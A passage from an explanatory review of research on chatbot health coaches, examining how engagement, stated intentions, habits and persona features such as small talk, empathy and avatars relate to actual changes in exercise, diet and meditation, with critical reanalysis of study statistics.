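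In medicine, a dose-response relationship means that a larger dose has a larger effect. Writers on health apps often use the term too, treating app use as the dose. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, for example, applies it to a study in which depression scores fell by more than 5 points among people who used the chatbot Wysa at least twice a week. But app users, unlike patients in a drug trial, choose their own dose, so changes in their health can affect how much they use the app. People who are improving may continue because the programme seems to be working, and people who are getting worse may come back because they need help.

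Six studies in Fu and colleagues' review looked at whether engagement was related to results. Their detailed findings are less consistent than the review's conclusion that higher engagement went with greater improvements, including more physical activity, better diets, less stress and more success in quitting smoking.

In a diet and exercise programme, people who completed at least eight weekly check-ins increased their physical activity slightly more than those who completed fewer (effect sizes of 0.65 and 0.51, with wide margins of error). But their diets improved less (2.60 against 3.66), which is the opposite of the review's conclusion. In a study of smokers, those who had more than four contacts with a chatbot and spent over 30 minutes with it in total were more likely to quit. The same was true of people in the comparison group who had that much contact with ordinary care, though the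 difference was smaller. More contact may help in both cases, or people determined to quit may turn up more often.

One study linked improvement in stress to feeling supported, which is not a measure of use. Another study, of Woebot, a chatbot that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, had contrary results. In *User Engagement Clusters of an 8-Week Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Hoffman, Flom and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 202 adults who had access to Woebot for eight weeks. Woebot's maker employed several of the researchers.

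They used a method that sorts people into groups with similar records, and gave it 39 measures of engagement. Thirty-two were weekly counts of app use, such as days active and messages exchanged. Six were ratings of the working alliance, meaning the bond with the chatbot and agreement with it on goals and tasks. The last was a question about how far people applied Woebot's suggestions in daily life. Three groups emerged:

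| Group | People | Applied suggestions to a large or very large extent | Average fall in depression score (scale 0–24) | Average fall in stress score (scale 0–40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Typical utilizers" | 81 | 44% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| "Early utilizers", who used the app most in the first week | 58 | 50% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| "Efficient engagers" | 63 | 71% | 5.3 | 4.1 |

The efficient engagers used the app least, reported the strongest working alliance and improved most. This result will appeal to anyone who believes in effective engagement, but the differences in app use were not statistically significant, so the efficient engagers may not have used it less. Fu and colleagues report that they improved more than the "other user groups", but the difference was significant only in comparison with the typical utilizers. The study also had no control group, so the chatbot may not have caused any of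 the improvement.

The groups also differed at the start. The efficient engagers rated themselves more resilient, and more of them had postgraduate degrees. Their depression scores were also somewhat higher, so they had more room to fall. The researchers asked about applying Woebot's suggestions, and took one of the two sets of alliance ratings, at the same time as they measured stress and depression in the eighth week. People who felt better by then may have given the chatbot some of the credit.

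The people who improved most were not the heaviest users, but this remaining finding is modest. Hoffman and colleagues cite an earlier study of a 14-week programme with a similar pattern, in which depression fell most among people who used it heavily and then rapidly stopped. These results make it unsafe to assume that a persona that increases chatbot use will also increase the benefit, though neither shows that using a chatbot less is good for people.

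### Why finishers can do better when a programme does nothing

Self-selection can produce a convincing relationship between use and improvement even when the programme has no effect. Suppose 100 people join such a programme. Forty are motivated and will improve by 5 points on a wellbeing scale whatever they use. The other 60 will improve by 1 point. Among the motivated people, 80% finish the programme, compared with 20% of the others.

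The finishers are then 32 motivated people and 12 others, and the non-finishers are eight motivated people and 48 others:

finishers' average = (32 × 5 + 12 × 1) ÷ 44 = 3.9 points

non-finishers' average = (8 × 5 + 48 × 1) ÷ 56 = 1.6 points

Finishers improve more than twice as much as non-finishers, although the programme did nothing for either.

Now suppose the designers add a friendly persona. Its only effect is to raise completion among the 60 less motivated people from 20% to 40%, so 24 of them finish instead of 12.

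| | Without the persona | With the persona |
|---|---|---|
| People who finish | 44 | 56 |
| Finishers' average improvement | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Non-finishers' average improvement | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Everyone's average improvement | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The persona didn't change anyone's wellbeing, but it kept more of the people who were going to improve less. A completer analysis, which looks only at the people who finished, would therefore suggest that the persona did harm, because their average improvement fell from 3.9 points to 3.3. By the same method, an irritating chatbot that drove away all 60 of the people who were going to improve less would appear very effective, with an average improvement of 5 points.

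*Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App* reports significant improvements in anxiety, depression, life satisfaction and wellbeing among people who came back to the app to repeat its questionnaires. Only 787 of its 3,237 users did so, and the analysis of anxiety appears to include 522 of them. The app may have caused the improvements, or users who improved may have been more likely to come back.

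The standard remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone in the groups researchers assigned them to, whether or not they used the programme. In the example, this correctly gives 2.6 points both with and without the persona. But it requires a final score from everyone, including people who gave up in the first week. When scores are missing, researchers must make an assumption about them. Eysenbach describes the cautious option of giving all dropouts a neutral or negative result.

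Average improvement can mislead when a persona affects who stays in the programme. If only the people who finish answer the final questionnaire, and the researchers assume no change for everyone else, the average improvement is 1.72 points without the persona and 1.84 with it. The persona seems slightly beneficial because more people finish with it, so more real improvements are counted. A persona with no effect on wellbeing can therefore look harmful, neutral or helpful, depending on how the researchers treat the people who left. The best protection is to keep collecting outcomes from people after they stop using the programme.

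Eysenbach also proposes a two-stage trial for programmes that lose many people early. Researchers wait until the casual users have gone, then randomly choose half of the remaining users to lose access. This shows whether the programme helps the people who keep using it, though not whether it would help anyone else. The trial works only if the benefit disappears when use stops. It would therefore suit a daily reminder better than a meditation course, because people who have learned to meditate will still know how after they lose the app.

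## Checking whether intentions become lasting practice

People who say they will exercise are more likely to do it than people who say they won't, so it is useful to ask people on the last day of a programme how likely they are to carry on. But nearly half of those who intend to exercise don't, a discrepancy psychologists call the intention–behaviour gap. Their answers therefore can't replace following them for months after the programme.

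### How well intentions predict behaviour

The best-known estimate comes from the psychologist Paschal Sheeran, who in 2002 pooled ten earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies that measured people's intentions at one time and their behaviour later. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) gives the average correlation as 0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Squaring that figure shows that differences in intention account for 28% of the variation in behaviour, the share that McDermott (2016) quotes.

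Later estimates are lower. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, combined six meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and behavior across 465 studies, meaning that intentions account for about 18% of the variation in behavior. For exercise alone, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies.

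Some of this correlation reflects consistency. Somebody who ran every week last month will probably intend to run next month, and will probably do so. In the studies that controlled for past behaviour, the correlation fell to 0.22, so intention accounted for about 5% of the remaining variation. Conner and Norman still class this as a medium to large effect. The lower correlation is also more relevant to a coach, whose purpose is to get people to do something they weren't doing before.

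### What happens when a programme raises intention

A correlation between intentions and behaviour doesn't show how much behaviour would change if a coach strengthened people's intentions. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) covers 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions, then measured everyone's behaviour. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. Prestwich et al. (2015) conclude that people's intentions control their behaviour less than the correlational studies had suggested.

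Conner and Norman report two similar reviews. In the 11 physical activity experiments that Rhodes and Dickau reviewed in 2012, intention rose by 0.45 but behaviour changed by only 0.15. McDermott's review of 25 experiments on activity and healthy eating was more encouraging, with changes of 0.64 in intention and 0.41 in behaviour. All three reviews included only experiments that had changed intentions, and many programmes barely change them. Across 77 studies of physical activity, the average effect on intention was 0.17.

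These figures give a rough idea of what to expect from the chatbots in Kumar and colleagues' first experiment, which raised stated intention by a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. If behaviour followed in the proportions above, it would change by somewhere between 0.07 and 0.16. A common rule of thumb gives the size of trial needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

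To detect an effect of 0.1, a study would need 1,600 people in each group. The effect might also fade, since Webb and Sheeran found smaller changes in behaviour when researchers followed people for more than 11.5 weeks.

### Why people don't do what they intended

Sheeran sorted people into four groups, according to whether they intended to act and whether they then acted. Most of the gap comes from "inclined abstainers", who mean to act and don't. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, express it as a fraction:

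gap = intenders who don't act ÷ all intenders

Rhodes and de Bruijn applied this to physical activity in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (2013) and found a gap of 46%. Jackson's *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity* (2023) reports that Feil and colleagues found a gap of 47.6% ten years later. Very few people became active without intending to.

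Some people fail to act on their intentions because they forget. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young people forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. Others miss the right moment, have second thoughts when it arrives, or find something more tempting to do. People in deprived circumstances act on their health intentions less often, perhaps because the same goal takes more of their time and money. A persona that only makes people more motivated would do little about these obstacles.

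### If-then plans and self-monitoring

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties an action to a particular moment, such as "If I have finished my morning coffee, then I will start the ten-minute video." A general intention, such as "I intend to meditate more," leaves the moment unspecified. With an if-then plan, the person notices the moment more readily and acts with less deliberation. Bloom's weekly plans, which fix the time and type of each activity, share some of these features.

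Sheeran and Webb cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which people who made if-then plans did 0.65 standard deviations better than people who only formed an intention. But planning had an effect of only 0.10 on intention itself in a meta-analysis that Conner and Norman describe. In McDermott's review, programmes that taught people to plan for setbacks were associated with lower intentions. An intention questionnaire could therefore miss most of the benefit of a coach that helps people plan.

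Self-monitoring means tracking one's own progress, for example in a diary. Across 138 programmes that encouraged it, people checked their progress far more often (effect size 1.98), and their behaviour changed too (effect size 0.40). The effect on behaviour was larger when people physically recorded their progress or made it public, and when they tracked the same thing the programme was trying to change. A coach that celebrates a 20-day streak of conversations may well increase chatbot use, so a coach meant to increase meditation should count days of meditation instead.

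Many people avoid checking their progress because they would rather not know, which Sheeran and Webb call "the ostrich problem". A warm, non-judgmental coach might make checking easier, which would be an advantage of a friendly persona, but this is still a conjecture.

### Habits, and what happens when the coach has gone

A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers without much thought. It forms through repetition in a stable setting, which takes time. In a 2010 study by Lally and colleagues, *How are habits formed*, volunteers chose a healthy action to do every day in the same situation for 12 weeks. Among those whose records fitted the researchers' model well, the action took a median of 66 days to become nearly as automatic as it would get. The times ranged from 18 to 254 days, with the longest extrapolated beyond the end of the study. A three-week trial like Mindy's would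 end before most people had formed a habit, even if they practised every day.

*Multi-Process Action Control in Physical Activity* (Rhodes, 2021) describes lasting exercise as the result of three layers of processes that build on one another: reflective, regulatory and reflexive. Roughly, a person decides to exercise, learns to manage it through plans and monitoring, and eventually does it partly out of habit. Intention matters most in the early stages. Sheeran and Webb report that experience with a behaviour at first makes intentions more stable, and so better predictors of that behaviour. With still more experience, habit takes over and intentions predict the behaviour less well.

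The cue for a habit matters a great deal because it may disappear when the programme ends. Someone who meditates after breakfast will still have that cue, but someone who relies on a notification from the chatbot will lose it. Sheeran and Webb recommend attaching a new behaviour to an existing habit, which a coach could help users do from the first week.

Research on who acts on an intention offers some clues about who keeps going after support ends, which has been studied less. Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022), in *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?*, found that people were more likely to follow through when their intentions were stable and didn't conflict with other goals, and when they enjoyed the activity, felt capable of it and saw themselves as active people. Stable intentions were the most consistent predictor, significant in 10 of 13 tests. In another study, the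 correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among people with unstable ones.

Intentions based on people's own beliefs about an activity also predict behaviour better than intentions based on social pressure, as self-determination theory suggests. Someone who meditates to avoid disappointing Mindy may stop when Mindy is gone, yet could rate their intention to meditate the same on a seven-point scale as someone who has come to enjoy it.

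### Flat scores and raised scores

Suppose 60 out of 100 people using a plain coach intend to meditate, and 30 of them do. A charming coach persuades another 15 people to say they intend to, but none of the 15 follows through, so there are still 30 meditators. A third coach is as plain as the first but sends a reminder at the right moment, and 42 of the original 60 meditate. On a questionnaire about intentions, the charming coach would score highest and the other two would score the same.

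Some real programmes seem to work something like the third coach. Besides their 47 experiments, Webb and Sheeran found 15 in which the treatment did not significantly change intentions (an average effect of 0.07), but behaviour still changed by 0.20. The average effect in the 47 experiments was 0.59 larger for intentions but only 0.16 larger for behaviour. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that programmes can change behaviour by routes that an intention score doesn't capture.

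If a persona increases exercise without raising intention, it probably does so mostly among people who already meant to exercise, because few people become active without intending to. People who sign up for a health programme are likely to have that intention already, so their intention scores have little room to rise. A persona that raises programme use but not intention may therefore still be useful, for instance because people open its reminders. Higher intention scores, meanwhile, may only reflect more hopeful answers.

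### Better plans and weaker intentions

Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested which features of a chatbot help people to set goals and make if-then plans. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited adults in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each of the 543 people in the analysis chose a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning Python, and worked on it with a chatbot for about 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions:

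- **Control:** two fixed messages explaining what makes a good goal and a good if-then plan.
- **Guidance:** a script that led people through the task step by step, with no language model.
- **Suggestions:** the same script, plus examples that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, tailored to the person's goal.
- **Feedback:** the same steps, but GPT-4o pointed out what was missing and stayed on a step until the person had supplied it.
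- **All three:** guidance, suggestions and feedback together.

Raters then scored the goals and plans. People rated their own commitment to the goal and answered a single question about their intention to act.

| Chatbot | Goal specificity (0–4) | Plan quality (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act (apparently 1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
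| Suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

The scripted chatbot, which used no language model, improved plans considerably. Adding feedback improved them further, but adding tailored suggestions alone did not. However, intention to act was about half a standard deviation lower with the full chatbot than with the control (*p* = .005).

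The gain in plan quality is less impressive than it looks, because the feedback chatbot required much the same elements that the raters gave points for. High scores therefore partly reflect compliance. The scoring rules were also strict about format, so "I will run tomorrow at 6pm" scored zero for not being an if-then statement, although it is a usable plan.

Schimpf and colleagues suggest that working out the details made people realise how much effort their goals would take, or that the chatbot's demands made the goals feel less like their own. The first effect could be helpful, since a realistic intention may be worth more than a naive one. The second would be a problem, because people tend to abandon goals that feel imposed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it ended after one session, so we don't know who went on to act. Given the research on if-then plans,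 the people with the weakest intentions may have done the most.

One result is relevant to friendly personas, although the experiment didn't vary the persona. People felt a stronger sense of human contact with the full chatbot than with the control, and those who felt it more strongly were more committed to their goals. The researchers estimate that the added sense of contact raised commitment by 0.08 points, while everything else about the chatbot lowered it by 0.32. They didn't assign people to feel human contact, so the 0.08 may not be a causal effect. The paper gives the overall effect on commitment as −0.10 and not significant in the main text, but as −0.24 and significant in an appendix. The averages in the table differ by 0.26, which is closer to the appendix figure.

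### CounselLLM and the wish to eat better

Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, got the opposite result for intention. Their chatbot, CounselLLM, is for people who know they eat badly but are unsure about changing. It runs on Llama 3, a small open model, with a prompt that combines a counsellor persona, information about diet and motivational interviewing, and 20 excerpts from real counselling sessions.

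The researchers first compared five versions of the chatbot on 27 written scenarios, adding one or more components each time. They counted how often the replies encouraged people to reconsider how their eating fitted their self-image. The version with only the persona did no better than the unmodified model. The most common kind of prompt invited people to picture themselves without the unhealthy habit. The persona-only version averaged 0.22 of these per reply, the unmodified model 0.52 and the full version 1.52. Most of the improvement came when the researchers added the counselling excerpts. The persona was a professional role with instructions, which is quite different from a joking dinosaur character, but the comparison shows that a role may add little by itself.

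For the second study, Bak and colleagues recruited 26 people (demographic figures cover 24) who had no plan to change their diet within a month but thought they might within six. Each person talked to both CounselLLM and the unmodified model for about ten minutes. The order varied, and each conversation was about a different dietary problem. Before and after each conversation, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to make an immediate change.

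Intention rose after both conversations, but by significantly more after CounselLLM (*F*(1, 22) = 23.43, *p* < .001). Knowledge and beliefs about the risks and benefits of diet did not change significantly. The researchers find this unsurprising, since ambivalent people usually know the arguments already. But their test of knowledge was weak. People talked about the topic for two minutes, and a program divided the number of ideas by the number of words, which does not measure whether the ideas were correct.

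The second study compared the full package with the unmodified model, so it can't show what the persona contributed. The unmodified model was also a weak comparison, because people complained that it wrote long, technical paragraphs and asked too few questions. The researchers didn't record what participants ate afterwards. They also watched every conversation live through screen sharing, so participants may have wanted to give an encouraging answer.

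Participants described CounselLLM as warm, but one found it unpleasant when the chatbot asked how their sugar habit fitted with the kind of person they wanted to be. The participant said the question made them take the problem more seriously. A chatbot that developers had tuned only to be pleasant might never ask such a question.

CounselLLM helped hesitant people think about their reasons for changing, whereas Schimpf and colleagues' chatbot made people who had already chosen a goal work out what it would involve. Talking about reasons plausibly raises intention, while talking about logistics plausibly lowers it, and a good coach probably has to do both. If so, a user's intention score would depend partly on which conversation came last.

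### What to measure and when

An intention question should refer to the behaviour that the researchers later measure. Jekauc and colleagues recommend matching the target, action, context and time. A general question about "being more mindful" is a poor match for a count of next week's meditation sessions, and the mismatch makes the gap between intention and behaviour look larger than it is.

Measuring intentions and activity once is not enough, because both vary within the same person over time. In one study, this accounted for about half of the variation in people's intentions to be active and more than three-quarters of the variation in their daily activity. Merely asking about intentions can also influence behaviour, so every group in a trial should get the same questions on the same days.

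For the mindfulness programme, a reasonable minimum would be:

| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Before the programme | Days of meditation in the past week; intention for the coming week, such as "How likely are you to meditate for ten minutes at home on at least four days?" |
| Each week of the programme | The same intention question; days of meditation in the week it refers to, including sessions outside the app |
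| Last day of support | Intention to continue without the coach; whether the person has an if-then plan that doesn't rely on its messages; how automatic the practice feels; stress over the past month |
| Three months after support ends | Days of meditation in one week, for everyone in the trial, including those who stopped using the coach; stress over the past month |
| More than six months after support ends | The same again, to see whether the practice has lasted |

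## Separating the persona's effect from the rest of the coach

Researchers have to compare two versions of a coach that give the same advice and send the same reminders but differ in social manner to find out what a persona does. Kumar and colleagues' trial didn't allow this comparison because it introduced Mindy's name, jokes, nudges and place in the email together. Several other experiments come closer. Three of them followed people's exercise for at least a month, and the more sociable agent didn't clearly lead to more exercise in any of them.

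### Laura with and without small talk

*Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (Bickmore and Picard, 2005) describes one of the first long studies of this kind. The programme, FitTrack, featured an animated exercise adviser called Laura. Laura spoke aloud, and users chose their replies from a menu. Bickmore and Picard call Laura a "relational agent", a computer character designed to build a lasting social and emotional relationship with its user.

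The researchers randomly assigned 101 adults to three groups for 30 days. Everyone recorded their activity, wore a pedometer, saw charts of their progress and could read about walking for exercise. Two groups also talked with Laura every day about their progress and obstacles. With one of these groups, Laura made small talk, joked, sympathised, referred back to earlier conversations and appeared closer on the screen. With the other, she did little or none of this.

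| Measure | No Laura | Plain Laura | Sociable Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond with Laura on day 27 (1–7) | – | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Wish to continue with Laura on day 30 (apparently 1–4) | – | 2.04 | 2.52 |
| Chose the sentimental farewell | – | 35% | 69% |
| Wish to continue with FitTrack on day 30 (apparently 1–4) | 2.93 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| Steps a day, days 22–30 | 9,052 | 10,435 | 9,523 |
| Days a week with over 30 minutes of activity, in the second week after the programme | 3.08 | 3.88 | 3.67 |

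People liked the sociable Laura more. On the last day they could sign off with "Bye" or "Take care Laura, I'll miss you", and twice as many chose the second when Laura had been sociable. Three people, all of whom had used the sociable Laura, pleaded with the researchers to leave the system running.

But people with the sociable Laura did not exercise more than the others. All three groups became more active during the month, with no significant differences between them. In the last nine days, people with the sociable Laura took about 900 fewer steps a day than people with the plain one, but given the margin of error, the true difference could be anything from about 2,700 fewer to 900 more. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, so there is no sign that the small talk kept people in the programme.

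The small talk also had little effect on how much people wanted to continue with the FitTrack exercise programme as a whole, although it did make them want more of Laura.

Most of the gains disappeared once the programme ended. Two weeks later, 63% of those who finished the study were no more active than at the start. The drop was largest in the group with the sociable Laura, at 2.55 active days a week, slightly more than the 2.37 with the plain Laura.

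Many participants were already active, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the least active people, about 45 of them. In the final week of the programme, those with either version of Laura exercised for over 30 minutes on an average of 5.7 days, against 3.4 days for those without. A daily conversation about exercise may therefore help inactive people, whatever the coach's manner. However, the researchers defined the subgroup partly by activity in the first week, when the coaching had already begun, so the groups may not have been alike at the start, which weakens this evidence.

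### The working alliance as a possible mechanism

A friendly manner might improve results by strengthening the working alliance, the mix of bond and agreement that Woebot's users rated. *The Effects of Health Care Chatbot Personas With Different Social Roles* (Nißen, Rüegger and colleagues, 2022) states that in psychotherapy with human therapists, a good alliance is robustly linked to patients' engagement, retention and treatment success. A persona would help in this way only if it strengthened the alliance and the stronger alliance changed behaviour.

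FitTrack offers some support for the first step. Laura's small talk raised scores for the bond but not for agreement on tasks or goals. That makes sense, since small talk doesn't give users a reason to agree with an exercise plan.

Even the result for the bond is shaky. Bickmore and Picard report *t* values, which compare a difference with its uncertainty, of 1.75 on day 7 and 2.26 on day 27. A standard test using their published averages and standard deviations, with about 30 people per group, gives only about 0.9 and 1.2, neither of which is significant. An adjustment for other variables might explain the discrepancy. The same test supports the result for the farewells, so people probably did warm to the sociable Laura.

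The second step is harder to establish. As with Woebot's users, people who are getting better may rate the alliance more highly for that reason alone. And a small improvement in the bond could have only a small effect on exercise. Suppose that the bond and exercise have a correlation of 0.3 and, generously, that all of it is cause and effect. FitTrack's difference in the bond on day 27 was about 0.3 standard deviations, so:

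expected effect on exercise = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 standard deviations

That is roughly 300 steps a day. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, a trial would need about 2,000 people in each group to detect it.

### A stronger bond but no more steps

*When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Rapp and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with a much larger difference in the bond. The researchers randomly assigned 280 students in Lausanne to walk alone, with another participant as a partner, or with Alex, an AI partner. Half of Alex's partners saw a human-looking avatar and half saw a cyborg. Everyone had a goal of 70,000 steps a week. The partnerships lasted three months, and the researchers kept counting steps for three more.

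Partners could chat and see each other's progress. Alex ran on GPT-4o and sent a message at 1 p.m. if there had been no contact for a day. The model also made up a step count for Alex each hour to give the user a manageable challenge. Participants knew that Alex was an AI.

On a seven-point scale, people with Alex rated the bond at about 4.0 to 4.5, and people with human partners rated it at about 2.6. This comparison favors Alex, because the human partners were strangers and some pairs never exchanged a message. One participant described getting curt replies as "like reaching out and getting rejected". However, people felt a stronger sense of another's presence with a human partner.

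Alex's partners didn't walk more than the others, although they should have if a strong bond led to more walking. The analysis of steps covered the 128 people who supplied data for the full six months. Between the start and the three months with a partner, weekly steps fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more among Alex's partners than among people who walked alone. Silacci and colleagues count this statistically significant difference as partial support for their prediction that partners would increase walking, but it is in the opposite direction.

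In direct comparisons, Alex's partners and people who walked alone did not differ significantly in weekly steps in any phase, so the results don't show that Alex discouraged walking. The statistical model also seems to account for differences in people's average step counts but not in how their steps changed over time, which can make a group difference look more certain than it is.

The paper also reports that people with human partners walked significantly more than people with the cyborg. The gap was 0.28 standard deviations during the partnership, but it was already 0.22 before anyone had a partner, so very little of it can be due to the partners.

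Most of these comparisons test far more than a persona, since Alex also came with messages, reminders and a rival's step count. Only the comparison between the two avatars isolates part of the persona, its appearance. Results for the two avatars did not differ significantly in the bond, how connected people felt or steps. In interviews, one participant said Alex helped them stick to their goals. Another said, "despite all the kind words I didn't get more motivated."

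### Three levels of empathy

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* comes closest to varying only a coach's manner. It compared three versions of an exercise coach on WhatsApp that used the same language model, talking points and stress exercises. One version had instructions not to show empathy, another kept the model's ordinary warmth, and the third detected cues such as self-criticism and responded to them as health professionals tend to. Over six weeks, each participant was due to use each version for two separate weeks, with a conversation every 48 hours.

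Of the 33 people who started, 16 left before trying all three versions and the researchers excluded another four, leaving 13 for the main analysis. On average, these 13 rated the non-empathetic version slightly higher than the empathetic one for enjoyment (3.86 against 3.70) and usefulness (4.06 against 3.87). Their intention to follow its advice was also slightly higher (4.36 against 4.23 on a five-point scale). None of these differences was significant.

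The paper's case for empathy rests mainly on change over time. The trend in intention was 0.011 points a day better with the empathetic version than with the non-empathetic one (*p* = .031), and confidence in following the advice showed a similar difference (*p* = .047). The paper calls this faster improvement, but intention may not have improved at all. In a model of this kind, the coefficient for time is the trend with the non-empathetic version, and for intention it was negative.

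The printed value of −0.09 points a day would mean a drop of nearly four points on a five-point scale in six weeks, so it is probably a misprint for −0.009. If so, intention fell slowly with the non-empathetic version and stayed about level with the empathetic one. The study tested several outcomes, apparently without correcting for the number of tests, so even this difference could easily be due to chance.

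Daily steps rose by about 69 for each day people spent in the study, or nearly 2,900 over six weeks, whichever version they used. There was no group without a chatbot, so the coaching may not have caused the rise. According to the abstract, more empathy was associated with a larger increase, but the evidence is very weak. Within a week, daily steps rose by an average of 99 (±824) with the empathetic version and fell by an average of 96 (±1,346) with the non-empathetic one.

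Another problem is that the versions always rotated in the same order, so after the first week the non-empathetic version always followed the empathetic one. Any benefit of empathy that lasted into the next week would have counted in favour of the non-empathetic version.

The researchers also report that half of the people who dropped out had last talked to the non-empathetic version, a third to the standard one and a sixth to the empathetic one. If these figures cover all 18 people who left early, the split was nine, six and three. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four.

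Several participants valued being asked whether they had exercised, which all three versions of the coach did. One felt "pressured to do something because it will ask me again". This fits the suggestion that Mindy's nudges mattered more than its jokes. But a warm manner may make such questions more effective. Another participant said the chatbot's supportive words made it feel as if a real person was watching, which was motivating. A third was afraid to criticise the chatbot in case it got angry, so the same feeling can also make people uneasy.

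### Roles, personality matching and trust

Nißen and colleagues studied German-speaking adults' first impressions of four scripted chatbots for a personality-coaching programme. Each participant used one chatbot, which played a university institute, an expert called Dr. Change, a peer called Milo or Mila, or the user's own inner voice. The chatbots differed in 13 features, including jargon, emojis, jokes, small talk and whether they used the formal or informal German word for "you". Participants went through three simulated days of coaching in about 16 minutes.

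Among the 202 people randomly assigned to a chatbot, the persona had no overall effect on closeness, the bond or the intention to use the chatbot (*p* = .88), but its effect depended on age. People under 40 felt a weaker bond with the inner voice than with the institute, by about one point, while people aged 40 or over felt a stronger bond with the inner voice than younger people did. A persona could therefore attract some users and put off others without changing the average. The effect was small, though, and most comparisons between particular chatbots were not significant.

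Another 49 people chose their own chatbot, and 29 of them chose the peer. Those 29 rated their bond with it at 5.28, compared with 4.54 among people randomly assigned the peer. Nißen and colleagues attribute the difference to the freedom to choose, but people who chose the peer probably already liked the idea of one, while the assigned group included people who would have preferred Dr. Change. A fairer test would compare everyone who had a choice with everyone who didn't.

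A coach can also match its manner to the user. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, asked 90 people to recall five moments from the past week and rate exercise messages that a coach might have sent at those moments. A language model wrote some of the messages using the person's scores on a personality test, for example with a warmer tone for agreeable people. Participants rated these messages no better than the others.

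However, people who happened to get a larger share of tailored messages gave higher ratings overall. Hofer and colleagues suggest that matching a user's personality may build rapport gradually, though they acknowledge that their design can't show this. The shares ranged only from 40% to 57%, a difference of four or five messages for someone who saw the average of about 26. The share depended on when the language model sent messages, not on random assignment, and everyone gave their ratings in a single session. It is hard to see how a few extra tailored messages could improve people's overall impression when they don't rate tailored messages any higher.

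A persona might also influence whether people check what they read, which matters because a likeable coach can still be wrong. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, had 57 people search for health information with one of two chatbots that differed in warmth and formality. The persona influenced how often people used the source pages. This effect, and the persona's effect on how risky people thought the chatbot was, depended on health literacy, the ability to find and understand health information.

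Degachi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which emojis raised ratings of mental wellbeing chatbots but lowered ratings of physical wellbeing chatbots. The same friendly touch may therefore please someone using a meditation coach but irritate someone who wants a running plan.

### How a manner that people don't notice could affect them

Some people in the empathy study rated the non-empathetic version as the most empathetic of the three, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, scored that version's conversations as clearly the least empathetic. Participants in Nißen and colleagues' study noticed differences in emojis, jokes and forms of address, but not in empathy.

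One explanation is that people don't look for empathy in an exercise coach, so they may not notice when it is missing. Many of the 106 people who answered the empathy study's first questionnaire preferred a more direct coach, and one participant "did not really care about it being empathetic".

A coach's manner could affect users even if they don't notice it. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion, people sometimes weigh the arguments for advice and sometimes rely on cues such as a pleasant tone. A warm reply might make a suggested walk seem like a better idea, even if the user couldn't say why. The empathy study uses this theory to explain how intention could improve with a version that people neither recognised as warmer nor preferred.

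The theory also gives a reason to expect little from a persona. Bickmore and Picard explain that a source's likeability matters mainly when a decision has little personal importance, and has little or no influence when the decision is important. People who join a study because they want to exercise more may care a great deal about that decision. Perhaps tone still affects the small daily choice of whether to go out in the rain, even if it doesn't affect the larger decision to get fit, but none of these experiments tested that.

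The empathy study's other evidence is that people gave higher ratings after conversations in which the chatbot expressed more warmth, but the correlations were weak (0.14 to 0.25). The warmth may have improved the ratings, or people who were enthusiastic that day may have drawn warmer replies. In any case, asking people whether they noticed or liked a persona can't establish whether it influenced them.

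### What samples of this size can detect

| Study | What varied | People and duration | Engagement or relationship | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bickmore and Picard | Laura with or without social behaviour; a third group had no Laura | 101 started, 84 completed the follow-up; 30 days, plus two weeks | More liking and more wish to continue with sociable Laura; higher reported bond | No significant difference in exercise between the two Lauras |
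| Silacci and colleagues | AI partner with a human or cyborg avatar, human partner, or no partner | 280 randomised, 128 in the step analysis; three months, plus three | Stronger bond with the AI than with a human partner | No significant difference in steps between AI partner and no partner |
| *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* | Three levels of empathy, in rotation | 33 started, 13 analysed; six weeks | Non-empathetic version often rated higher, but not significantly; better trend in intention with the empathetic one | No significant difference in steps |
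| Nißen and colleagues | Four social roles; assigned or chosen | 251; one session | No overall effect of role on bond or intention to use; some differences by age | Not measured |
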